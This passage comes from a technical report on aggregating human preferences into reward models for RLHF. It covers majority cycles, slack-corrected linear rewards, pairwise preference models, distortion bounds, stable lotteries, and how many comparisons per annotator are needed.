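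Suppose the annotators are the three voters from the earlier majority cycle, so two thirds prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. If the embedding separates all three responses, there is no merging loss. But to match these majorities, the reward differences $r(a) - r(b)$, $r(b) - r(c)$ and $r(c) - r(a)$ would each have to equal the log-odds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and so add up to 2.08. The differences always add up to zero, so no reward function can match all three majorities. The best-fitting one gives all three responses the same reward and predicts one half for every pair, with an agreement cost of 0.057.

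If the embedding instead merges all three responses, $\tilde p$ is one half for every pair, so the agreement cost is zero and the merging loss is 0.057. Merging only $a$ and $b$ has the same effect, because one third of the annotators prefer $a$ to $c$ and two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, which averages to one half. The total is the same in all three cases.

We now add a bad response $e$ and assume that 90% of annotators prefer each of the other responses to it. The table averages the losses over the six pairs.

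| Responses that the embedding merges | Merging loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.212 | 0 | 0.212 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 |
| None | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Separating $e$ from the rest removes most of the loss, but separating $a$, $b$ and $c$ from one another gains nothing, because their majorities form a cycle that no single reward per response can fit. It doesn't violate the axioms either, since no pair is unanimous and PMC requires nothing when there is such a cycle.

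### Disagreement without cycles

The agreement cost can be positive even when there is no cycle. Suppose two thirds of annotators rank $a \succ b \succ c$ and the rest rank $c \succ b \succ a$. A reward can put the responses in the majority's order. But the majority is two thirds on every pair, while the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a larger majority for $a$ over $c$ than for $a$ over $b$ or $b$ over $c$. The best rewards have an agreement cost of 0.006, about a tenth of the cost of the cycle. A measured agreement cost could therefore come from many small departures from the formula as well as from a few cycles.

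A finer embedding also does not always increase the agreement cost. Take nine responses with qualities from 1 to 9, and suppose that every annotator prefers the better of any two. If an embedding merges them into the groups $\{2, 4, 9\}$, $\{1, 6, 8\}$ and $\{3, 5, 7\}$, a response from the first group beats one from the second in five of nine pairings. The second group beats the third by the same margin, and so does the third against the first, so the groups form a cycle even though every annotator has the same ranking of the nine responses. An embedding that separates all nine removes the cycle.

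If a larger embedding keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes, any reward built on the smaller one is still available on the larger one. Adding features in this way therefore can't raise the lowest possible total on the same data. The split between the total's two parts can still change, because finer features can reveal cycles and so turn merging loss into agreement cost.

### Experiments with larger embeddings

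The researchers estimated both terms for simulated annotators and for three real datasets. There were several types of simulated annotator, and their utilities combined a shared ranking, a cyclic part that varied by type, and noise. The embedding gave each response a string of binary digits, and using more digits separated more responses. The real datasets were joke ratings from Jester, rankings of kinds of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot replies from MT-Bench. Two pretrained text encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, turned these items into features. For each embedding size, the researchers fitted one score to each group of merged responses.

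On the real data, as in the simulation, the merging loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off between describing responses in detail and ranking them consistently.

Cycles alone can't explain a rise in the total. In the simulation, each larger embedding kept all the digits of the smaller ones, so with the best possible scores the total would never have risen. The rise may have happened because the fitting, which used gradient descent with shrinking steps, stopped short of the best scores when there were many groups. Developers have another reason to limit the detail of an embedding. With a fixed number of comparisons, smaller groups mean less data for each score, so the scores become less reliable for new comparisons.

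In practice the embedding usually changes during reward training, and the language model's responses change afterwards. The researchers simulated this over ten rounds. In each round they fitted a reward and then multiplied each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, as in the idealized last step of RLHF. The total loss and the merging loss grew over the rounds, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the size of the embedding.

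For a fixed embedding, the merging error, which is the average squared difference between $p$ and $\tilde p$, rises if the response pairs that become more common are the ones the embedding describes worst. Fitting the reward to the current responses does not prevent this. The process can settle only when all responses still in use have the same reward, since otherwise the next round changes their probabilities again. Standard RLHF also penalizes moving far from the original language model, but these repeated rounds omit that penalty.

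### Scores for pairs instead of responses

No embedding can remove the cost of a true cycle as long as each response has a single reward. A model that scores pairs of responses directly can avoid it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector and computes the preference between two responses from both vectors. In its simplest form, with two numbers per response, the log-odds that people prefer $a$ to $b$ are

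$$u_{a,1}\, u_{b,2} - u_{a,2}\, u_{b,1}.$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ reverses the sign, as it should. If the vectors for $a$, $b$ and $c$ have length 0.89 and point 120 degrees apart, the formula gives log-odds of 0.69 for $a$ over $b$, for $b$ over $c$ and for $c$ over $a$. This reproduces the cycle of two-thirds majorities.

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds the difference between two responses' Bradley–Terry rewards to a cyclic score from the General Preference Model. The split between the reward and cyclic parts is exact if the vectors average to zero, as the three vectors above do. For the four responses in the table, the Bradley–Terry reward could put $e$ below the others, and the cyclic part could fit the preferences among $a$, $b$ and $c$.

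Pairwise scores fit the annotators' preferences better but no longer provide a ranking, so PO and PMC don't apply to them in their usual form. The last step of RLHF also needs a new goal, because a cycle has no best response. One option is Nash learning from human feedback, whose goal is a random mixture of responses that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time. Hollender and Kraiczy note that it coincides with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. For $a$, $b$ and $c$, the mixture gives each a probability of one third.

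## Correcting the reward candidate by candidate

A polynomial or a network changes the reward across whole regions of feature space in order to fix a few candidates. In October 2026, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy proposed a more targeted change in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They keep the reward linear and give each candidate $c$ a private correction, which they call *slack*:

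$$r(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

Slack makes every ranking possible. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ have feature values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward ranks $b$ first. With a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for $b$, the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2, so $b$ ranks first. But with unlimited slack the features would be pointless, because the corrections could produce any ranking even if every weight were zero. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore look for the smallest total slack that makes the axioms hold, and use it to measure how far the votes are from what a linear reward can express.

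Statisticians had already used rewards of this form to rank sports teams, universities and other items with known characteristics. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) adds a separate score for each item to a weighted sum of its features. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) adds a penalty that sets most of these individual scores to zero. Both methods fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible, whereas Nasipuri and colleagues impose the axioms as constraints.

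### The least-slack program

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the list of majority preferences that the reward must respect. If the majorities form no cycle, $\mathcal{P}$ contains all of them, including the unanimous ones. The least-slack program is

$$\min_{\theta,\, \varepsilon} \; \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \geq \eta \;\text{ for every } a \succ b \text{ in } \mathcal{P},$$

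with every weight between −1 and 1. The margin $\eta > 0$ is the smallest gap in reward that counts as a preference. Without it, setting all weights and corrections to zero would satisfy every constraint by tying all the candidates. The limit on the weights keeps the margin meaningful, since otherwise a feasible ranking could meet any margin by scaling up its weights.

In the earlier seven-candidate profile, $a^*$ beats every other candidate, but no linear reward can rank it first. With a margin of 0.4, the program returns the weights $(1, 0.6, 0.2)$ and corrects only the reward of $a^*$.

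| Candidate | Linear part | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^*$ | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| $c_1^+$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $c_2^+$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $c_3^+$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $c_3^-$ | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| $c_2^-$ | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| $c_1^-$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The corrected rewards give exactly the majority ranking, with a gap of 0.4 at every step.

If the majorities form a cycle, no reward can respect all of them. One option is to keep only the unanimous preferences as constraints, but then a single cycle removes every majority constraint, even those outside the cycle. Suppose four candidates have the feature values 0, 1, 2 and 1.5, and three voters rank them 4123, 4231 and 3124. Candidate 4 beats each rival by two votes to one, but the other three form a cycle and no pair is unanimous. The program then has no constraints, so a weight of 1 with no slack is optimal, and it ranks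 candidate 3 first.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead order the candidates by their number of majority losses and drop only the majority preferences that contradict this order. In the example, candidate 4 has no losses and the other three have two each. If the tie-break ranks those three numerically, the program drops the majority preference for 3 over 1 and keeps the other five.

This method never drops a unanimous preference, because the candidate everyone prefers has fewer losses, just as it has more wins under Copeland's rule. A candidate that beats all others has no losses, so its wins also stay on the list. The corrected reward therefore satisfies PO, PMC and Condorcet consistency for any ballots, feasible or not.

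It also takes a single linear program, far fewer than LCPO (leximax Copeland subject to PO) can need.

### How much slack a profile can need

In the seven-candidate profile, halving the margin to 0.2 halves the weights and the correction, so the total slack is 2.375 times the margin as long as the weights stay within their limits. Expressing slack as a multiple of the margin makes profiles easier to compare. For candidates at 0, 1 and 2, ranking the middle one first, as in $b \succ c \succ a$, takes a slack of 1.5 times the margin.

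With zero weights, the corrections alone have to space the candidates one margin, $\eta$, apart. If they are centered on zero, their sizes add up to $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$ for $m$ candidates, where the brackets mean rounding down. The least possible slack can't exceed this total, so seven candidates never need more than 12 margins of slack. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the total stays below a constant if $\eta$ is at most about $1/m^2$. This requires a smaller margin for a longer list, and the number of margins can still grow with the square of the list's length.

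They prove that it sometimes does. In their construction, all voters submit the same ranking, and the candidates' feature vectors are so close together that weights between −1 and 1 can create a gap of at most half a margin. The corrections must supply the other half for every pair, which requires a total correction of at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$.

The construction also works for rankings that a linear reward could produce, so nonzero slack doesn't rule out a linear reward. For such a ranking, the least slack is zero only if the margin $\eta$ is at most $\kappa$, the largest margin that weights between −1 and 1 can achieve.

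The three medical answers from the start of the report show the difference. Their majority ranking, $a \succ c \succ b$, has $\kappa = 0.25$. With a margin of 0.5, the program returns the weights $(0.83, 1)$ and lowers the reward of $b$ by 0.33. These weights already rank the answers correctly without the correction, which only widens the gap between $c$ and $b$ from 0.17 to 0.5.

If the slack is zero, a linear reward can respect every preference on the list. Proving that no linear reward can requires either a feature-balanced flow or a version of the program with no limit on the weights, in which the least slack is zero exactly when the preferences are feasible.

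The program also treats a three-to-two majority as just as certain as a five-to-none majority, so slack can come from a vote that would have had the opposite result with different annotators. Fan and colleagues allow for this noise when testing whether the features explain all the scores, by checking whether the fitted individual scores are larger than chance would produce.

### A new response gets no correction

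Only the listed candidates have corrections, so a response outside the list gets the linear part alone. Suppose the language model writes a response with features $(0.26, 0.25, 0.25)$, a slight improvement on $a^*$ that all three voters prefer. Its reward is 0.46, while the corrected reward of $a^*$ is 1.4, so the rewards rank these two nearly identical responses in the opposite order from every voter.

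Individual scores in statistical models have the same limit. In simulations with 25 items and 500 comparisons, *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) found that combining individual scores with features recovered the items' true scores better than either alone. But the gain was on items that appeared in the comparisons. Fan and colleagues' "out-of-sample" predictions are for the same items with new features, such as a sports team in a later season.

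Nasipuri and colleagues therefore expect developers to deploy only $\theta$, but the least-slack program doesn't choose $\theta$ to be used alone. In the seven-candidate profile, the program's weights, used alone, rank $a^*$ third and reverse two majority preferences, whereas voter 1's weights reverse only one.

Their own example shows a larger difference. Four candidates each have a single feature, and one voter ranks them $c_3 \succ c_2 \succ c_4 \succ c_1$. With a margin of 1, the least-slack program returns a weight of −1/62, or about −0.016.

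| Candidate | Feature | Linear part | Correction | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_3$ | −1 | 0.016 | 1.016 | 1.032 |
| $c_2$ | −2 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| $c_4$ | 60 | −0.968 | 0 | −0.968 |
| $c_1$ | −3 | 0.048 | −2.016 | −1.968 |

The total slack is 3.03, and the corrected rewards follow the voter's ranking. Without the corrections, the ranking is $c_1 \succ c_2 \succ c_3 \succ c_4$, which reverses four of the six pairs in the voter's ranking. Any positive weight gives $c_4 \succ c_3 \succ c_2 \succ c_1$, which reverses only two.

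The outlier, $c_4$, causes this. A tiny negative weight puts it a full margin below $c_2$, which removes the need for one correction. The same weight puts the other three candidates in the wrong order, but they are so close together that this adds only 0.016 or 0.032 to the gap that corrections must supply for each pair. Minimizing slack limits the size of the linear part's errors but not their number.

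### Penalizing the linear part's errors

Nasipuri and colleagues' second program, the penalized program, adds a charge for every preference on which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. It has the same constraints and minimizes

$$\sum_c |\varepsilon_c| + \lambda \sum_{a \succ b \text{ in } \mathcal{P}} \max\big(0,\; \eta - \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the program penalizes these shortfalls. The second sum is a hinge loss on majority preferences, so for large $\lambda$ the program comes close to ordinary loss minimization with majority labels. The total slack can rise with $\lambda$, but never above $(\eta + \Delta\sqrt{d})\lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two candidates in $\mathcal{P}$.

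The program is a relaxation of one that adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each pair that falls short, whatever the size of the shortfall. When $\lambda$ is large enough, solving the unrelaxed program minimizes the number of such pairs, but it requires integer variables, and no fast method solves such programs in general.

The relaxation changes the result in the four-candidate example. Nasipuri and colleagues report that the penalized program with $\lambda = 30$ returns a weight of 0.0158, with a slack of 4.95 and only two reversed pairs. But the program as they define it returns −1/62 for every $\lambda$, because that weight minimizes both the slack and the total shortfall, which is 5.10 there and 6.89 at 0.0158. The flat penalty does produce the better ranking once $\lambda$ exceeds about 30.5, when it selects a weight of 1, which requires a slack of 64.

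The penalized program also doesn't guarantee PO for the linear part. When candidates are ordered by their number of losses, both programs use only the majorities from the votes, and Ge and colleagues proved that every majority-only rule with a linear output fails PO. Developers could require the weights alone to satisfy every unanimous preference, as LCPO does, but the program would then have no solution when no weights satisfy all of those preferences.

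### Simulated voters

Nasipuri and colleagues compared both programs with linear Bradley–Terry training. They counted how many preferences in $\mathcal{P}$ the weights alone reversed, using $\eta = 0.00001$ and $\lambda = 10$.

In the main simulation, 11 voters ranked 50 candidates with 25 random features each. The ballots came from a Mallows model, which scatters votes around a central ranking. A random weight vector produced that ranking. Votes are identical at dispersion 0 and uniformly random at dispersion 1 (*Map of Elections*, 2024). The simulation used the normalized scale described in *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025), on which a vote at dispersion 0.5 disagrees with the central ranking on a quarter of all pairs, on average.

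Over 20 runs at each of 11 dispersion levels, the penalized program reversed the fewest unanimous preferences and the fewest majority preferences. Bradley–Terry training reversed substantially more preferences than either the penalized program or the least-slack program, and the gap widened as the votes became more dispersed.

That widening is little evidence that the programs would give good rewards for new responses. At dispersion 1, the votes are unrelated to the features, so any majority among the 11 random ballots is due to chance. A method that reproduces more of these majorities has fitted noise, and its weights would predict the majority on a new pair no better than a coin toss.

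In a smaller simulation with six candidates and five features, neither program reversed anything at any dispersion, because five features make every ranking of six candidates feasible.

Another simulation varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 200, with 3 voters, 25 candidates and 10 features. Reversals generally fell and slack generally rose as $\lambda$ increased, though not at every step.

### The Habermas Machine elections

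The real data are the Habermas Machine rankings from the section on majority rankings. Google DeepMind built the machine to help people find common ground. PrefLib, a library of voting data, stores the rankings as 2,710 separate elections, each with five voters and four candidates. The table gives the full results for the trials that pooled 500 of these elections.

| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous reversed | Other majorities reversed | Total slack | Time |
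|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-slack program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% | 0.0021 | 5 min |
| Penalized program | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% | 0.0025 | 12 min |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% | none | 50 min |

The reduction from the Bradley–Terry rate of 17.51% to 1.39% is 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%. The paper's introduction calls it a 16.12% reduction.

The slack is also small. Four candidates need at most four margins, so corrections totaling 0.02 could have satisfied all 500 elections on their own. The least-slack program needed about a tenth of that total.

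The comparison favors the programs because they aim directly at the majority preferences that the test counts, while Bradley–Terry training fits the vote shares. Bradley–Terry training can reverse a narrow majority even when the features don't constrain the rewards, so some of its reversals come from how it weighs votes. Training it on majority labels would have separated this effect from the benefit of the new programs.

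The limit on the weights also affects the methods differently. The programs need gaps of only 0.00001, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss for a four-to-one vote is lowest at a gap of about 1.39. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that limiting the length of the weight vector can make Bradley–Terry training reverse a preference even with a single voter. The solver also stopped after at most 100 iterations, so it may not have reached the lowest loss.

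With fewer features, the advantage shrinks. Nasipuri and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the 768 features and repeated the test.

| Questions | Features | All reversed, penalized program | All reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous reversed, penalized program | Unanimous reversed, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 22.8% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.5% | 23.4% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
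| 500 | 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

In the last four rows, Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the penalized program, although it reversed more preferences overall. This is probably because a 5–0 vote influences the Bradley–Terry weights much more than a 3–2 vote does, while the penalized program applies the same penalty rate to both.

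### No test on new responses

All these rates measure reversals on the comparisons that determined the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists accuracy on held-out pairs, which training didn't use, among the ways to evaluate a reward model. Nasipuri and colleagues report no such test. Their results show how closely one weight vector can match the majorities on a given list, but not how well it would rank a new statement.

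With this many features, a close match is weak evidence of a pattern that generalizes. Cover's coin-toss formula for the share of feasible rankings, extended to separate questions, gives 768 features in general position about even odds of reproducing random rankings of 400 four-candidate questions, and the trials had only a quarter more questions than that.

The results with fewer features are consistent with this explanation. With one feature per question, the penalized program reversed 14.5% of preferences on 100 questions and 13.3% on 500. With one feature for every two questions, it reversed 22.8% on 100 questions and 20.6% on 500. The error depended much more on the number of features per question than on the total number of features.

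There are also reasons to expect worse results on new statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that the Habermas Machine predicts each participant's ranking from an opinion the participant wrote. The 768 features describe only the question and the statement, so they omit the machine's main input.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows how such a test can work. It trained linear rewards on a frozen embedding, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, and measured their accuracy on test comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback. The reward trained on UltraFeedback comparisons did best. Accuracy depended on the size of the learned reward gaps and on how well the training comparisons connected to the test distribution.

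A held-out test on the Habermas Machine data would need no new votes. Each trial used 500 of the 2,710 elections, so the other 2,210 could be used to count how many majority and unanimous preferences the fitted weights reverse.

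## How much welfare can be recovered from rankings and few comparisons

PO and PMC depend on which of two candidates each voter prefers and ignore how strongly. Suppose $a$ has features $(1, 0)$ and $b$ has features $(0, 1)$. Of 1,000 voters, 999 have the weights $(0, 1)$ and one has $(0.51, 0.49)$. A rule that copies this last voter satisfies PO, but it picks $a$, which gives the voters a total utility of 0.51. Picking $b$ would have given them 999.49. (A voter's utility for a candidate is the reward under that voter's own weights.)

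Some researchers therefore judge a voting rule by how much of the attainable utility it can lose.

### Distortion on a fixed list

The *distortion* of a rule on a given profile is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\text{total utility of the best candidate}}{\text{expected total utility of the rule's choice}}$$

over all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 4 means that the voters might get only a quarter of what the best candidate would give them. The ratio is only informative if each voter's utilities have a fixed scale, and the usual choice is that they are nonnegative and sum to 1.

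Suppose two voters prefer $a$ to $b$ and a third prefers $b$, as in the first example of the section on averaging. If the rule picks $a$, the worst case is that the first two voters are indifferent and the third cares only about $b$. Total utility is 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so the distortion is 2. Picking $b$ has a distortion of 5. Picking $a$ with probability 8/13 and $b$ otherwise lowers the distortion to 1.44, because no set of utilities makes both outcomes bad.

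The losses grow quickly with more candidates. In one example, eight voters choose among ten candidates, and each voter has a different favorite. Four voters rank $a$ second and the other four rank $b$ second. If the rule picks $a$ or $b$, every voter may care only about their favorite, so the choice may provide no welfare. If it picks a favorite whose supporter ranks $b$ second, that supporter may value all ten candidates equally, while the four voters who rank $a$ second may split their value equally between $a$ and their favorites. The totals are then 0.1 for the winner and 2.1 for $a$, a distortion of 21. With 100 candidates, the same construction gives a distortion of 2,451.

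Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that, with $m$ candidates, the best possible distortion for rules that pick a single winner grows in proportion to $m^2$. They found a lottery that does much better, with a distortion of at most $2\sqrt{m}$. No rule can guarantee less than about $\sqrt{m}/2$.

These bounds guarantee little when the candidates are all the texts a language model could write. Even for the 130,000 or so responses in OpenAI's training data, $2\sqrt{m}$ is about 720. The bound also gets worse with every response added to the list, including an exact copy of one already there.

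### Features in place of candidates

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, prove bounds that depend on the number of features $d$ and not on the number of candidates. They assume that voters have linear utilities and add three conditions:

- No voter or candidate has a negative number in their vector.
- The numbers in each vector sum to 1.
- Each voter's vector is a weighted average of the candidates' vectors, which ensures that every voter values some candidate.

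The first condition is restrictive because text embeddings usually contain negative numbers. The second fixes how much each voter counts, a choice that can change the winner (see the section on averaging).

If every candidate has a single feature of its own, the linear model is the classical model with $m = d$, so the classical lower bounds still apply with $d in place of $m$. But adding a copy of a candidate no longer matters, because it puts no new limits on the voters' weights.

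Some classical rules don't benefit from this. The harmonic rule, for example, picks a response uniformly at random half the time, and otherwise picks one with probability proportional to a score that gives $1/k$ points for $k$th place. Suppose all voters have the weights $(1, 0)$, one response has features $(1, 0)$, and 999 copies of another have $(0, 1)$. The harmonic rule picks the good response only 6.7% of the time, and more copies would lower this percentage.

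Distance-based models avoid the problem differently. They represent voters and candidates as points, and the goal is to minimize the total distance from the voters to the winner. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) notes that the best single-winner rule then has a distortion of 3, and lowers the figure for lotteries to 2.1441. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik point out that linear utilities fit this model if the distance is 1 minus the utility, but that a small ratio of distances doesn't imply a small ratio of utilities. If two responses have average utilities of 0.01 and 0.10, their average distances are 0.99 and 0.90, so the ratio of distances is 1.1 but the ratio of utilities is 10.

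### How to build a stable lottery

The best rule in the linear model relies on a *stable lottery*, an idea from committee elections that *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced. Suppose $n$ voters elect a committee of $k$ candidates. For any candidate $c$, count the voters who prefer $c$ to every member of the committee. The committee is stable if this count is below $n/k$ for every $c$, so that no group big enough to deserve a seat agrees on a candidate they all prefer to every member.

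Sometimes no committee is stable. In Cheng and colleagues' example, six voters elect three of six candidates. Three voters rank $a$, $b$ and $c$ on top, in the cyclic orders $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$. The other three do the same with $d$, $e$ and $f$. Every committee has at most one member from $\{a,b,c\}$ or at most one from $\{d,e,f\}$. If $a$ is the only member from its group, two voters, exactly $n/k$, prefer $c$ to every committee member, so the committee is unstable.

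A stable lottery is a random choice of committee for which the *expected* count is below $n/k$ for every candidate. In this example, one such lottery picks a trio by coin toss, then draws two members at random from it and one from the other trio. Every candidate's expected count is 2/3, well below $n/k = 2$, even though each committee in the lottery is unstable.

A two-player game shows why such a lottery always exists. One player chooses a committee, and the opponent chooses a candidate $c$ and scores one point for each voter who prefers $c$ to every member of the committee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lottery exists if the first player has a good reply to every random strategy the opponent might announce. One such reply is to draw $k$ candidates independently from the opponent's strategy. The opponent's candidate is then one of $k + 1$ independent draws from the same distribution,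 so the chance that a given voter strictly prefers it to all the others is at most $1/(k+1)$. The expected score is therefore at most $n/(k+1)$, which is below $n/k$. A computer can find the lottery by simulating repeated play of the game, and the gap between these two bounds makes an approximate solution good enough.

### Why the number of features is enough

A stable lottery protects large groups with strong preferences. Ebadian and colleagues combine it with a uniform draw from all $m$ candidates, which gives every voter an expected utility of at least $1/m$. Their bound depends on the number of candidates because of this draw.

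Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik replace the uniform draw with one that gives every voter at least $1/d$. If the average vector of the drawn candidates were $(1/d, \dots, 1/d)$, every voter would get exactly $1/d$, because each voter's weights sum to 1. The candidates may not allow that average, so the rule chooses probabilities whose average vector $x$ has the largest possible product of entries. At this maximum, moving $x$ toward any voter's vector $v$ can't increase the product, which implies that $\sum_i v_i/x_i \le d$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

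$$1 = \Big(\sum_i v_i\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i \frac{v_i}{x_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i v_i x_i\Big) \le d \,\langle v, x \rangle,$$

so the voter's expected utility $\langle v, x \rangle$ is at least $1/d$.

With probability $1/2$, the *linear stable lottery rule* uses the draw just described. Otherwise, it draws a committee of $k = \sqrt{d}$ candidates from a stable lottery and picks a random member.

Let $U^*$ be the total utility of the best candidate $c^*$. A voter who doesn't prefer $c^*$ to the whole committee likes some member at least as much, so the members together give that voter at least as much utility as $c^*$. For each other voter, they fall short by at most 1, the highest possible utility. Stability makes the expected number of these voters less than $n/k$, so the members' expected combined total is at least $U^* - n/k$. Let $S$ be the expected total from a random member and $P$ the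 expected total from the other draw. Since $P \ge n/d$, the shortfall $n/k$ is at most $(d/k)P$, and therefore

$$kS + \frac{d}{k} P \;\ge\; U^*.$$

With $k = \sqrt{d}$, this gives $(S + P)/2 \ge U^*/(2\sqrt{d})$. The distortion is at most $2\sqrt{d}$, however many candidates there are.

For 768 features, that guarantees the voters only about 1.8% of the attainable utility. The classical lower bound implies that no rule can guarantee more than about 7%.

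### Single winners and hidden features

The stable lottery requires only rankings, but the other draw requires the candidates' features. If the features are unknown, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik use a stable lottery alone, with committees of $2d$ members, which still requires knowing the number of features, $d$. Some candidate always has a total of at least $n/d$, so the shortfall of $n/(2d)$ is at most half of $U^*$. A random member therefore has an expected total of at least $U^*/(4d)$.

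The proposed rule for picking a single winner is *max coordinate plurality*. It shortlists the candidate with the highest value on each feature, and then the voters choose from the shortlist by plurality. Each voter has a weight of at least $1/d$ on some feature, and some shortlisted candidate has at least $1/d$ of that feature, so every voter's favorite on the shortlist is worth at least $1/d^2$ to them. The winner is the favorite of at least $n/d$ voters, so total welfare is at least $n/d^3$. Ordinary plurality has no such bound, since its distortion can grow with the number of voters and candidates.

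| Output | Features | Best known distortion | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Known | order $\sqrt{d}$ | order $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Lottery | Unknown | order $d$ | order $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Single winner | Known | order $d^3$ | order $d^2$ |
| Single winner | Unknown | no bound in $d$ known | order $d^2$ |

For 768 features, $d^3$ is about 450 million, so the single-winner bound shows only that the loss is finite.

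Actual ballots are usually much less extreme than the worst case. For a given profile, linear programs can find the winner or lottery with the lowest distortion. This works because total utility depends only on the voters' average weight vector, and the ballots limit the values that vector can take. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik tested these optimal choices on film ratings from MovieLens, with 100 voters and 25 films, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. The worst-case distortion for these ballots fell as they added features, although the theoretical lower bounds rise with the number of features. When they measured the loss with the fitted utilities instead, even plurality did surprisingly well.

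Noisy answers also carry information about how strongly people feel, as in the Moral Machine system. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to bound the distortion of Nash learning from human feedback, the lottery method from the section on richer rewards. If people choose the worse response 1% of the time when the difference is as large as possible, the distortion is at most about 2.34.

### One comparison from each voter

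Annotators provide far less than complete rankings. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask what a developer can learn from one or two comparisons per person. They treat the voters as random draws from a large population and scale every weight vector to length one. They also assume the developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction.

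Suppose each voter answers one comparison in a uniformly random direction $q$. Let $y$ be 1 if the voter prefers the response that lies in direction $q$ from the other, and 0 if not. For a voter with weights $v$, symmetry implies that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,q\,] = c_d\, v, \qquad c_d \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}},$$

because the directions that the voter prefers are spread evenly around $v$. Averaging $y\,q$ over all voters and dividing by $c_d$ therefore estimates the population's average weight vector. That vector gives every candidate's average utility, so one comparison per voter is enough to find the response with the highest welfare.

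The number of voters needed to estimate the whole vector with error $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 768$ features, an error of 0.1 requires about 240,000 voters. Scoring a single response requires far fewer. If its feature vector has length one, the standard error with $T$ voters is at most $\sqrt{\pi/T}$ for any number of features, so about 31,000 voters reduce it to 0.01.

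Single comparisons can find a nearly optimal response even when complete rankings can't. A ranking of a fixed list only confines a voter's weights to a cone, and more voters with the same ranking don't narrow it. With single comparisons, different voters answer questions about different directions, and together their answers show where the population's weights lie. The two papers also measure error differently. A response worth 0.001 when the best is worth 0.01 has a distortion of 10 but falls short by only 0.009.

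The estimate requires evenly spread directions, as does Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem about PO. On such data, Bradley–Terry training points toward the same average.

### What a second comparison adds

One comparison per voter isn't enough to tell how divided a population is. Suppose half the voters in one population have weights close to $(1, 0)$ and half have weights close to $(-1, 0)$, while in another population the weights are close to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. If the two halves of each population mirror each other, every comparison splits both populations evenly. But half the first population strongly likes a response at $(1, 0)$ and the other half strongly dislikes it, while voters in the second population are nearly indifferent to it.

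Asking each voter to make two comparisons distinguishes the two populations. For the directions $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, about half the voters in the first population prefer both. In the second, almost nobody does, because a voter who prefers one almost always rejects the other.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* describes a population by its *moments*. The first moment is the average weight vector, the second consists of the average of each product of two weights, and so on. Two comparisons per voter determine every moment, and therefore the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per voter gives information only about the odd moments, because a voter who prefers $q$ rejects $-q$. A second comparison adds the even moments, because any even product of weights can be split into two odd ones, and two answers from the same voter show how these vary together.

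The number of voters needed can be very large, though. If each voter makes $k$ comparisons, the number needed for the $k$th moment grows roughly as $d^{\lceil k/2 \rceil}$. If each voter makes only two, the paper's bound grows as $d^{3k+2}$. For the third moment, that is $d^2$ with three comparisons per voter and $d^{11}$ with two.

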